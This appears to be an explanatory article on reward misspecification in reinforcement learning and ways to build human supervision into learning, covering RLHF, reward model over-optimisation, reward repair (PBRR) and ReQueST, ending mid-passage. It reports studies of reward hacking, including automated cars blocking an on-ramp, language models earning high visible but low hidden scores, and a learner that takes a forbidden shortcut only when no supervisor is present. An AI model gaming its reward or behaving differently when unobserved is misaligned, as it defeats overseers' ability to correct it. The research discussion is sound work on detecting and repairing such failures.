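# Human supervision inside learning algorithms as a check on misspecified objectives

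## What a misspecified objective is and where a person can check it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for what it did, and adjusts itself to earn high scores more often. Its designers decide how to compute the score, but they can seldom write down everything they care about, so the program may learn to score highly through behaviour that nobody wanted. One response is to build human judgement into the learning algorithm. People compare behaviours, approve or veto actions, take over the controls or answer requests for help, and the algorithm uses their responses to change what the program does. Whether this works depends on what is wrong with the score and whether the person can notice it.

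### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the learner observes a *state*. For a self-driving car this might be its own position and speed and those of the cars around it. The learner picks an *action*, such as how hard to accelerate, and the environment moves to a new state, partly by chance. The learner then receives a *reward*, a single number. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy once produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions. The *return* of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for less:

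return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Because trajectories are partly random, training aims to raise the expected return J(π), the average return over all the trajectories a policy π might produce.

Developers train language models in the same way, treating the text so far as the state and each added piece of text as an action. The reward comes either from an automatic check, such as testing whether a mathematical answer is correct, or from a reward model, a network trained on human judgements to predict the reward a person would give. Training with a reward model of this kind is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

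### When the best policy is the wrong one

The *true objective* is what the people responsible want. Nobody has it in writing, but for the sake of a definition one can suppose a true reward function that captures it. Training uses a *proxy reward* instead, something the designers are able to compute. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, define misspecification by comparing two policies. Let π_proxy be the policy with the highest expected return under the proxy reward, and π_true the policy with the highest expected return under the true reward. The proxy is misspecified in a given environment if

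J_true(π_proxy) < J_true(π_true)

where J_true is the expected return under the true reward. In words, the policy that is best for the proxy earns less of what people want than the best available policy would.

The definition is about policies, so a proxy can have every number wrong and still be harmless. Doubling all the rewards, for example, doesn't change the best policy. The definition is also relative to an environment, so a reward that works on one road may fail on another. Finally, it concerns the *best* policy for the proxy. A weak learner may never find that policy, so a faulty reward can look sound when the learner is weak.

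*Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on the proxy and badly on the true objective, but researchers disagree about how low the true score must be. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, adopt a stricter test from earlier work by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, which counts a policy as hacking only if its true return falls below that of a *reference policy*, a known, acceptable but imperfect policy. Under this test, a learner that beats the reference but falls short of the ideal is not hacking, even though its reward is misspecified. The stricter test is more practical for supervision because a person can watch the reference policy, whereas nobody can show them the ideal one.

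Rewards go wrong in recognisable ways. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine faulty proxies in four simulators (road traffic, a COVID-19 epidemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid) and sorted them into three kinds:

- **Misweighting.** The proxy contains the right considerations in the wrong proportions. People may want short commutes and also gentle acceleration, to keep carbon emissions down, while the reward puts too small a penalty on acceleration.
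- **Ontological.** The proxy measures the same concept by a different quantity. Congestion can mean a long average commute or a low average speed, and the two can come apart.
- **Scope.** The proxy covers too small a stretch of space or time. A city that monitors speed only on its highways may push the congestion onto local streets.

Five of the nine proxies led to policies with low true reward: three of the four ontological ones, one of the four misweighted ones and the single scope error. The experimenters designed these proxies for the experiments, so the counts don't measure how often real rewards fail.

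The insulin simulator also shows that whether an objective counts as misspecified depends on who defines the true one. Pan and colleagues treated the patient's expected costs as the true reward and medical risk as the faulty proxy, having in mind a patient who could not afford the safest treatment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reversed these roles in the same simulator, treating health as the true objective and cost as the faulty proxy.

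### The blocked on-ramp

In one of the traffic cases tested by Pan and colleagues, automated cars must merge from an on-ramp into a stream of simulated human drivers on a motorway. People want a short average commute, but the reward is the mean speed of all vehicles. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the automated cars on the ramp. Mean speed rose because the cars on the motorway, which greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, no longer had to brake for merging cars. Average commute time rose too, because the people in the automated cars were stuck on the ramp.

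Suppose blocking the on-ramp earns a return of 30 on the proxy and merging earns 25, but people want merging. A learner that has tried both will settle on blocking. To reverse the choice, someone has to subtract more than 5 points from blocking or add more than 5 to merging. Reward repair is a way to calculate such a correction from people's comparisons.

A learner's measured score can be much the same whether or not it does what its designers want. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small test worlds in which the learner sees one reward while a hidden "performance function" records what the designers want. In one of them, the learner must reach a goal past a movable box. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that pushing the box straight down earns 45 visible points but only 35 hidden ones, because the box ends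 up where nobody can move it back. A slightly longer route earns 43 on both, so pushing the box down gains 2 visible points but loses 8 hidden ones.

Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 trajectories per policy and found it negative only in the on-ramp case. In other cases it was clearly positive, but the learners still hacked the reward. Evidence that a proxy usually agrees with people is therefore weak reassurance, because a learner trained hard to raise the proxy may end up in the situations where that agreement fails.

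In four of the five harmful cases, the behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size, so tests on a smaller network would have missed the problem. Pan and colleagues also tried automatic detectors, which compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted one. In the on-ramp case, a person looking at the ramp would see a queue of stationary cars, but the detectors gave a problematic policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one only between 53% and 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

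### Harm from learning itself

A correct reward does not make learning safe. Suppose the designers of the automated cars replace mean speed with commute time and add a heavy penalty for collisions. A learner that starts with no knowledge still has to collide to learn that squeezing into a small gap causes collisions. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) make the same point about model-free learners in general, which do not predict the consequences of their actions. Without prior knowledge, such a learner will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and received the penalty, a problem called *unsafe exploration*.

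Leike and colleagues class a problem as one of specification if the visible reward and the hidden performance function differ. If the two are identical and the learner still runs into problems, they class it as one of robustness, which includes safe exploration. Their example of safe exploration is a robot with a correct reward that has to cross an island without ever touching the water during training, because the water would break it.

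The distinction matters because more training reduces the harm when the reward is correct, leaving the damage done during training as the main difficulty, but can increase the harm when the reward is wrong. On Riverraid, Pan and colleagues saw true reward rise along with a misweighted proxy early in training and then fall as training went on. Safety limits do not help much with a wrong reward either. Singha (2026) points out in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* that a learner can respect every constraint on dangerous actions and still hack its reward. The cars on the blocked ramp, for example, hacked their reward without hitting anything.

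Language models seem to find it much easier to avoid the water on the island than to avoid a hidden penalty. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave text versions of the grid worlds to four models from 2025, with no training on the task. All four scored close to the maximum on the island, but in a world with a hidden penalty, GPT-5-mini earned 28.1 visible points and only 13.4 hidden ones. The models were not learning during these runs, so the island result is not direct evidence about safety during training, though it suggests that they have enough general knowledge to stay out of the water without falling in first. The prompts also left out the goal of each world, which may explain part of the gap between GPT-5-mini's visible and hidden scores. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because in a boat-racing world one model improved a good deal when told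 to complete laps and still did worse than another model that had no such instruction. When Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between visible and hidden scores widened.

Researchers often treat misspecification and unsafe exploration together, mainly because the same person can deal with both. Someone who can veto a car's actions can prevent harm without knowing whether the car's reward is wrong or the car has yet to learn better. Experiments also mix the two. Saunders and colleagues had a person block actions in three Atari games. In Pong, they made the bottom of the screen a forbidden zone. The game's score gives no reason to avoid that zone, so the score is a misspecified reward. In Space Invaders and Road Runner, the score does give a reason to avoid the forbidden outcomes, but the learners did not become good enough to act on it.

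### Where a person can enter

Before the system has done anything, a designer can show people an imagined trajectory, such as a car stopping at the top of the ramp, and ask whether they would want it. Once the system has acted, at least in simulation, people can compare recordings, and they can easily choose between a blocked ramp and a smooth merge. The overseer can also approve or reject single steps without waiting for the outcome of a whole trajectory, so that the reward for braking on the ramp depends on whether braking there looked sensible.

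The remaining forms of supervision take place while the system is acting. A person can block an action before it takes effect or take over control. Takeover is common in robotics, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) observes that most methods still rely on the operator to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. If the learner requests help when it is unsure, the person doesn't have to watch all the time, but a car that is confident in blocking the ramp will not request help.

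Any of these checks must meet three conditions.

**The person must see the behaviour in time.** If they are comparing simulated recordings, that means before the cars go on the road. If they are vetoing actions, they may have only a fraction of a second. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warned in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a learner may explore too often for a person to check each action, or too fast for a person to judge it. Saunders and colleagues slowed their games down while the person was watching, but motorway traffic can't be slowed down this way.

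**The person recognises it as bad.** The blockage is obvious to someone who can see the whole ramp. Someone who sees only a few seconds of one car waiting may mistake it for careful driving, and someone who sees only the average speed will think the system is doing well.

**The algorithm changes as a result.** If the overseer reports the blocked ramp but training continues on the same reward, the learner will keep blocking it. The change also has to last when nobody is watching. Leike and colleagues built an environment in which the learner can tell whether a supervisor is present and loses 30 points for taking a shortcut only when one is. The policy with the highest visible return avoids the shortcut when the supervisor is present and takes it when the supervisor is away.

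The first two conditions become harder to meet as tasks grow longer and more complicated. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues named this difficulty "scalable oversight" ("scalable supervision" in their abstract). They meant cases where people can evaluate an objective but lack the resources to do so often. Their example was an office-cleaning robot that should throw away sweet wrappers but set aside lost phones. Asking everyone in the office would settle each case, but the robot cannot ask about every object, and signals that are easier to check, such as the absence of visible dirt, miss part of what people want. They suggested giving the learner the true reward on a small fraction of its attempts and having it learn which of the easier signals predict the reward on the others. Researchers now also use the term for a harder case, in which a person could not reliably judge the system's work even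 with plenty of time.

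## Learning or repairing a reward from people's comparisons

RLHF relies on the fact that people can recognise good behaviour they could not define. Few people could write a reward function for a backflip, but most could watch two attempts by a simulated robot and pick the better one. An algorithm can use choices like these to learn a reward from scratch or to correct the errors in one that a designer has already written.

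### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the procedure on which later work builds. It trains a policy and a reward model side by side, through three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
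2. The program takes pairs of short clips from the resulting trajectories and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls them equally good or declines to compare them.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and its latest version goes back to the policy.

The learner never sees a game score or any other written reward, so everything it knows about the task comes from the comparisons.

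A person's answer concerns a whole clip, whereas the policy needs a reward for each step. The *Bradley–Terry model*, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the two. Let R₁ and R₂ be the sums of the predicted rewards over the two clips. Then

P(person prefers clip 1) = sigmoid(R₁ − R₂), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Equal sums give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

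Training adjusts the reward model to make the person's answers as probable as possible. For each comparison, the *cross-entropy loss* is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave the person's answer. If the model gives clip 1 a 73% chance of being chosen, the loss is 0.31 when the person picks clip 1 and 1.31 when they pick clip 2. Reducing the total loss raises the predicted reward of steps that keep appearing in the preferred clips and lowers it for steps that keep appearing in the others.

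People sometimes make mistakes even when the difference is large, but the formula implies that they hardly ever do. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10% of the time. This caps the predicted probability at 95%, which limits how far one careless answer can distort the reward.

They also tried to show the person the most informative pairs. They trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as the person would see, and showed the person the pairs on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks, this did worse than picking pairs at random. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, found no benefit from the method and went back to random pairs.

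The clips lasted one to two seconds. People shown much shorter clips spent most of their time working out what was happening. Longer clips gave more information per query but less per frame, so the experimenters chose the shortest length that avoided this delay.

### What the comparisons achieved

The first tests used eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each task or game had a real reward that the learner could not see, so the experimenters could check the result against it. Most of the human labels came from contractors who had read only a one- or two-sentence description of the task. In other runs, the labels came from a program that always chose the clip with the higher real reward.

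With 700 comparisons, the robot policies nearly matched policies trained on the real reward. Human labels were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as simulated ones, except on a four-legged robot, where they did better, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer clips in which it stood upright. The Atari results, with 5,500 human comparisons per game, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking, and the policy beat one that a comparable algorithm had trained on the game's own score. In Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

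A robot also learned to do repeated backflips, for which nobody had written a reward, from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. The experimenters labelled these comparisons themselves. The results with human labels on the standard tasks come from single runs, so they show that the method can work but give little evidence of how reliably it does.

People answered a typical query in three to five seconds and saw less than 1% of the learner's experience. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

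### Why labelling has to continue during training

In one variant of the experiment, simulated people compared clips only at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a policy that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so the same rally repeated indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of what the game rewards from the early clips. As the policy improved, it reached situations that were not in those clips, and no new comparisons corrected the reward model there.

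Ibarz and colleagues isolated this problem more cleanly. They trained policies on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 comparisons each, most of them simulated, after first having the policies imitate an expert player. They then took the reward model from the most successful run of each game, froze it and trained a new policy on it from scratch. In no game did the new policy do significantly better than the original, even though the reward model had already finished learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed.

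The frozen reward models had worked well for the policies trained alongside them. When one of those policies started to exploit an error in its reward model, clips of the exploit appeared among the queries, the annotator ranked them lower, and the reward model changed. A new policy can find a different error, and a frozen model does not change in response. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only with frozen models. When labeling continued, they still saw scores drop temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong.

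In the on-ramp example, this means a person can correct the reward only after the cars have started blocking the ramp. That is harmless in a simulator but would do harm on a real road, which is one reason to ask people about behaviour that the system has generated but not carried out.

Collecting more labels during training also doesn't help if the person's answers are systematically wrong. In Montezuma's Revenge, human labels failed where simulated labels succeeded, partly because people penalised deaths and the game's score does not.

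### How far to optimise against a reward model

Developers of language models often cannot collect new labels throughout training, so they need to know how far they can optimize against a fixed reward model before the results get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting human judgments at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used its choices as labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models to score highly on one of these smaller models and tracked the gold score.

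The gold score rose at first and then fell, a pattern known as *over-optimisation*. To describe it, the experimenters measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two probability distributions over responses. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gain in gold score was close to

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)
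reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n responses and the reward model picks one. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where the constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data, and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the language model could be optimised further against them before the gold score fell.

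Gao and colleagues suggest that α and β reflect two kinds of error. The reward model's scores contain some noise, so optimisation partly selects responses that scored well by chance. This slows the improvement, which affects α, but under standard assumptions about the noise it would not make the gold score fall. The fall comes mostly from responses unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were better in every comparison used to train the reward model, it may keep scoring longer answers higher well past the length at which they stop being useful.

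This account also explains why fresh labels help. Suppose the developers divide a distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same at each stage and the distances add up, the total gain is

k × (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The extra term, βd log k, is the benefit of returning to people for new labels k − 1 times. Doing so limits the kind of error that makes the gold score fall, but the loss from noise remains. Gao and colleagues derived this formula from their other results and did not test it with repeated labelling.

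A common safeguard is a *KL penalty*, which lowers the reward as the language model moves away from its starting point. In these experiments the penalty did no better than stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Some newer methods drop the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly to fit the comparisons, but they have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula above also describes how these methods deteriorate, with GPT-4 as the judge. Correcting for response length did not prevent the deterioration and may have made it worse.

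Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to better gold scores, but they could not find a clean rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, have since proposed one. Its logic is fairly simple. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and they carry no information about the quality of any other response. The most that a policy can do with the data is to pick the best response it has information about. If the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of n random responses beats the average by roughly σ√(2 log n). A limit K on the KL divergence restricts the gain in a similar way. Together these give

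gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The divergence K should therefore grow in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller K wastes some of the labels, and a larger one invites over-optimisation. The returns on labelling shrink quickly: going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the achievable gain by only about 41%.

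To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons that a 70-billion-parameter model had labelled. With noise-free labels, the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. The trend held with enough added noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

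No people took part in that test, and the policies selected or reweighted existing responses without further training. The bound also assumes that whoever chooses the pairs knows nothing about the quality of the responses. In Christiano and colleagues' procedure, the queries change with the policy as it improves, so the bound does not apply to it directly. Aouad and colleagues list this case as future work.

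Another recent approach reduces the reward wherever it looks unreliable. Singha trains several networks to estimate the long-term value of each action, collects several human-style ratings of it, and gives the action less credit if the estimates or the ratings disagree. In grid worlds this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but the raters were simulated. The method also assumes that disagreement increases with the error in the reward. That is plausible for unfamiliar situations but much less so for the blocked on-ramp, where networks trained on mean speed could all give blocking a high value.

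### Treating a written reward as evidence

Learning a reward from scratch discards what the designer already knew. The mean-speed reward mishandles the on-ramp, but it correctly favors keeping traffic moving, and a reward model would need many comparisons from people to learn that.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed keeping the written reward but not taking it literally. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target, preferably on dirt paths rather than grass. She tests it on maps with only dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which her reward wasn't designed to handle, and drives into it.

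Their method asks which true rewards could have led Alice to write what she wrote. It assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that work well where they test them:

P(proxy | true reward) ∝ exp(β × J_true)

Here J_true is the expected true return of the behaviour that the proxy produces *in the training environment*, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Applying Bayes' rule to this gives a probability for each possible true reward. Alice's maps had no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava heavily explains her choice as well as one that ignores lava. The robot then plans for the worst of the plausible rewards and goes around the lava.

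The method worked in small grid worlds, even when the robot had no sensor reading that stood for lava. It needs a list of candidate rewards that includes one close to the true reward, and it has to solve a planning problem many times. Planning for the worst case also makes the robot avoid anything unfamiliar, even if it is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expected that the robot would eventually need to ask the designer questions.

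The on-ramp example shows a more basic limit of inverse reward design, which assumes that the proxy is reliable in the environment the designer wrote it for. Mean speed fails in that environment, so a robot using this method would take the blocked ramp as evidence that Alice wants the ramp blocked.

### Preference-Based Reward Repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use people's comparisons to find and fix errors of this kind. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), leaves the written reward as it is and learns a correction g to add to it:

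corrected reward = proxy + g

The designer's reward and the correction g each assign a number to every transition (a state, the action taken there and the state that follows). The correction is a neural network whose output starts at zero, so the first policy trains on the designer's reward alone.

Each round begins by training a policy on the current corrected reward. The program then records trajectories from this policy and from a reference policy, such as a simple heuristic or an older system. A person compares the trained policy's trajectories with the reference policy's. Finally, the program refits g to all the comparisons collected so far.

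A KL penalty keeps the learner close to the reference policy, so a poor reference limits the learner's performance. PBRR uses the reference only for contrast. Once the learner has discovered how to block the on-ramp, all of its trajectories may show a blocked on-ramp, and comparing two of them gives the reward model no information about merging. The reference policy's cautious, human-like driving isn't ideal, but it includes merging, and the person can say that they prefer it.

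Suppose, as before, that blocking scores 30 on the proxy and merging scores 25. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the person prefers merging is then sigmoid(25 − 30), or about 0.7%. If the person does prefer merging, the loss is about 5. A correction of −8 on blocking reduces its score to 22. The probability rises to sigmoid(25 − 22), or about 95%, and the loss falls to about 0.05.

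Adding 8 to merging would have produced the same probability, as would subtracting 4 from one and adding 4 to the other. The comparison alone cannot decide between these options, and it matters which one the algorithm picks. The merging trajectory came from an imperfect reference policy. Raising its score also rewards whatever else that policy did, such as braking too often. PBRR therefore adds two penalties to the usual loss:

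loss = L_fit + λ₁ L_agree + λ₂ L_disagree

**L_fit** is the cross-entropy loss, computed with the corrected reward. It keeps the correction from ignoring what people said.

**L_agree** applies to pairs of trajectories that the original proxy already ranks as the person does. It is the average of g(τ₁)² + g(τ₂)², where g(τ) is the discounted sum of the corrections along a trajectory τ. It prevents damage to parts of the reward that were already right. For example, if the person and the mean-speed proxy both prefer a smooth merge to a pile-up, there is no reason to change either score, but a neural network that has just learned to give stationary cars a lower reward might change them by accident.

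**L_disagree** covers the pairs that the original proxy ranks the wrong way round. It averages the squared correction, g(τ)², over the preferred trajectories only, which discourages the algorithm from fixing the ranking by inflating the score of the behaviour the person chose. With λ₂ = 0.1, adding 8 to merging gives a penalty of 6.4, adding 4 to merging and subtracting 4 from blocking gives 1.6, and subtracting 8 from blocking gives zero.

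L_disagree suits a proxy that gives too much reward. Most proxies behind reward hacking seem to do this, by rewarding something that deserves no reward. If a proxy instead gives good behaviour too little reward, the correction has to raise it. λ₁ and λ₂ therefore shrink from round to round, so that the comparisons eventually outweigh the assumption that the proxy's reward is too high.

Repair takes several rounds because fixing one error may expose another. Once blocking scores only 22, the learner might discover that creeping up the ramp at walking pace scores 27. The next comparisons would pair creeping with the reference policy's merging, and g would change again.

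### Tests of reward repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested PBRR in four simulated environments, each with a proxy known to cause reward hacking.

| Environment | Steps per trajectory | Fault in the proxy | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 300 | Rewards mean speed, so automated cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few runs of a standard model of human driving |
| Pandemic | 192 | Omits the political cost of lockdowns, so restrictions stay high when infections are low | Imitates real responses to COVID-19 |
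| Glucose | 5,760 | Puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health | Imitates a few runs of a simple insulin controller |
| Tomato garden (grid world) | 100 | Gives points at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes |

They compared it with five alternatives. One optimised the proxy with a penalty for straying from the reference policy and collected no comparisons. Two learned a reward from scratch, one using the method of Christiano and colleagues and the other adding the same kind of penalty. The other two learned a correction to the proxy using the standard loss, one with the penalty and one without. Policies trained on the true reward showed how much was achievable.

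After two rounds of comparisons, PBRR was well ahead of every alternative in three environments and level with learning from scratch in the fourth, traffic. By the end, it matched or beat every alternative in all four environments, and its policies outperformed the reference policy in each. The other methods' performance often rose and fell as comparisons accumulated, which is a serious drawback in practice because a developer who cannot measure the true objective cannot know when to stop. PBRR still performed well when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network, which suggests that the reference policy need not be a good example of the task.

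These are averages over three random seeds, which is few for methods this variable. PBRR's advantage over every alternative was statistically significant in at least one round in each environment except traffic. The on-ramp results are therefore good evidence that PBRR repairs the reward, but not that it does so better than learning a reward from scratch.

Two ablations, each removing one component, indicate that PBRR needs both of its parts. When the experimenters replaced its three-part loss with the standard one, PBRR was less stable and did worse in all four environments, because the corrected reward began to favour the reference policy's mistakes. When they instead gave the three-part loss to the other repair methods, those methods needed more comparisons than PBRR in every environment except traffic.

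A repaired reward should also keep working when a policy is trained on it for longer than during the repair. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, longer training left the results the same or improved them. In glucose control, the results eventually got worse because the repaired reward was still an imperfect proxy. Further optimisation exposed errors that the comparisons had not covered, as it did with the reward models of Gao and colleagues.

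The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of human comparisons. A program generated every preference from the true reward, using the same Bradley–Terry formula that the loss assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had the program compare complete trajectories because earlier research had found that people don't judge short segments by adding up their rewards, so simulating choices between segments that way would have been unrealistic. But a real overseer would have to compare two glucose records of 5,760 steps each, and it isn't clear how well anyone would do that. Complete trajectories also make the learning problem harder, because a preference between them doesn't identify which steps made the difference.

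Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove regret bounds for one version of PBRR, but the bounds do not cover their experiments, which used a different version. *Regret* is the return lost by not using the best policy from the start. If returns are a linear function of known features, the total regret of the version they analyze grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. That version sometimes sets the reference policy aside and compares whichever two policies would reduce its uncertainty most. Finding those two policies is impractical with neural networks, so the experiments always used the reference policy.

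A separate theorem, closer to the tested version, states that if the policy stops changing from one round to the next, it is at least as good as the reference policy. By then the person has compared the two policies, and the corrected reward agrees with every answer. If the reference had been better, the corrected reward would have reflected that, and training would have changed the policy. The theorem assumes that the person compares every possible pair of trajectories and answers without error, based on regret. The simulated answers were noisy and based on returns, so even this guarantee does not strictly apply to the results.

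### Other corrections to a written reward

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, also added a learned correction to a written reward at around the same time. They wanted to teach robots with fewer comparisons, and they started from rewards that were more incomplete than harmful, such as the distance between the gripper and the object. They used the standard cross-entropy loss and limited the correction to between −1 and 1 at each step. Their method has no reference policy, so people compare the learner's own attempts with each other.

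In two simulated robot tasks, the written rewards alone led to success rates of at most 60%, and adding the learned correction raised this to 100%. The method also worked when the written reward had the wrong sign, because the correction network receives that reward as an input and can learn to reverse it. Starting from a sensible written reward also made the learner less sensitive to wrong labels. When 10% of the labels in a button-pressing task were wrong, the success rate was 98.8% with a hand-written reward and 16% without one. When 15% were wrong, the rates were 46% and 2.3%.

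Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built their own version of residual reward models with a different training algorithm, and in their tests it did less well than PBRR. A robot arm that starts by reaching roughly towards a button will sometimes press it, so its attempts differ in ways that a person can rank. The attempts of a learner that has settled on an exploit vary much less, and the proxy keeps steering it back to that exploit.

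Cao and colleagues included a small trial with human labels. Five volunteers answered 400 queries about a robot opening a window, and the learner with the written reward succeeded sooner and more often than the one without. But the volunteers could see a running total of reward above each clip as a hint, so the trial doesn't establish how well people would have judged the clips without that hint. The policies that later controlled a real robot arm had trained on simulated labels.

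Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, correct the written reward only by adding penalties. They assume that this reward describes the task adequately but leaves out side effects, such as a robot breaking a vase while crossing a room. The robot chooses the form of feedback, such as approvals, corrections or rankings of two actions, that is expected to give the most information for the person's effort. So far they have tested this only in simulation, with feedback that is always accurate.

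Their account of rankings illustrates a general weakness of comparisons, which show which of two behaviours is better even when both are bad. If both actions would break a vase, the person still has to choose one, and the robot records the chosen action as acceptable. PBRR is less exposed to this problem when its reference policy is one that people already accept, because behaviour that they judge better than that policy should also be acceptable.

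## Asking people to judge imagined behaviour before the system acts

Comparing recorded behaviour is safe only where the learner can misbehave in a simulator, and many tasks have no simulator. One solution is to learn one from recordings. A *world model* is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action, so it can generate trajectories that never took place. People can judge these imagined trajectories to improve the reward before the learner acts.

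In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into an algorithm called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"). The program starts without information about the rewards, the unsafe states or how the environment responds to actions. The person can recognise good and unsafe behaviour but has limited time.

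### How ReQueST works

1. The program collects trajectories with nobody supervising, in the original experiments by acting at random, and trains a world model on them.
2. It searches inside the world model for short trajectories that would be informative to ask about.
3. A person labels each transition in these trajectories as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. The program retrains its reward model on all the labels so far and returns to step 2. The loop ends when the person is satisfied with what the queries show.
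5. The learner starts to act in the real environment. It uses the world model to look for the sequence of actions with the highest total predicted reward, carries out the beginning of that sequence and plans again, a technique called *model predictive control*.

The reward model is a group of four classifiers. Their average gives the probability of each label, and each label has a fixed reward:

predicted reward = P(good) × R_good + P(neutral) × R_neutral + P(unsafe) × R_unsafe

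In one of the test tasks, the reward was 1 for a good transition, −10 for an unsafe one and 0 for any other. A transition with a 5% chance of being good and a 15% chance of being unsafe therefore scores 0.05 − 1.5 = −1.45, so the learner avoids places that are probably harmless but might not be.

### Four kinds of query

In each round, the program composes one trajectory of each of four kinds.

- **Most uncertain.** The classifiers disagree about this trajectory. It exposes boundaries that the labels have not settled, such as exactly where a dangerous area begins.
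- **Highest predicted reward.** This exposes bad behaviour that the reward model scores as good.
- **Lowest predicted reward.** This shows whether the reward model has the right idea of danger. It also adds unsafe examples to the training data, which otherwise contain few.
- **Most novel.** This trajectory is as far as possible from everything the person has labelled. It can expose errors that all four classifiers share, which their disagreement cannot reveal.

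The highest-reward query searches for high-scoring behaviour in much the same way as the learner will, so it can find behaviour that the reward model overrates and show it to a person before deployment. For example, if a reward model gave high scores to fast-moving motorway traffic, the query could show automated cars waiting on the ramp, and the person could label the waiting as bad before any car did it.

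Reddy and colleagues saw this happen in a navigation task where a learner on a square map must reach a goal and avoid a trap. The first training data were a few demonstrations in which the states became good as the learner moved up and to the right into the goal. From these, the reward model predicted even higher rewards past the goal in the same direction, so the first queries chosen for highest predicted reward landed in the far corner. The simulated user labelled them neutral, and later queries moved to the goal.

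The search covers only behaviour that the world model can generate within the length of a query. An exploit that takes a thousand steps to yield reward will not appear in a 50-step clip.

### Realistic queries and informative ones

A search for extreme trajectories tends to produce impossible ones. ReQueST therefore chooses the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how well the trajectory fits the kind of query, such as how much the classifiers disagree about it, and p(τ) is its likelihood under the world model. The likelihood depends on how common the starting state is and how plausibly each state follows from the one before. It does not penalise unusual *actions*, so the program can still ask about behaviour that nobody has tried.

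Suppose the program is choosing between three clips for the motorway, with invented scores:

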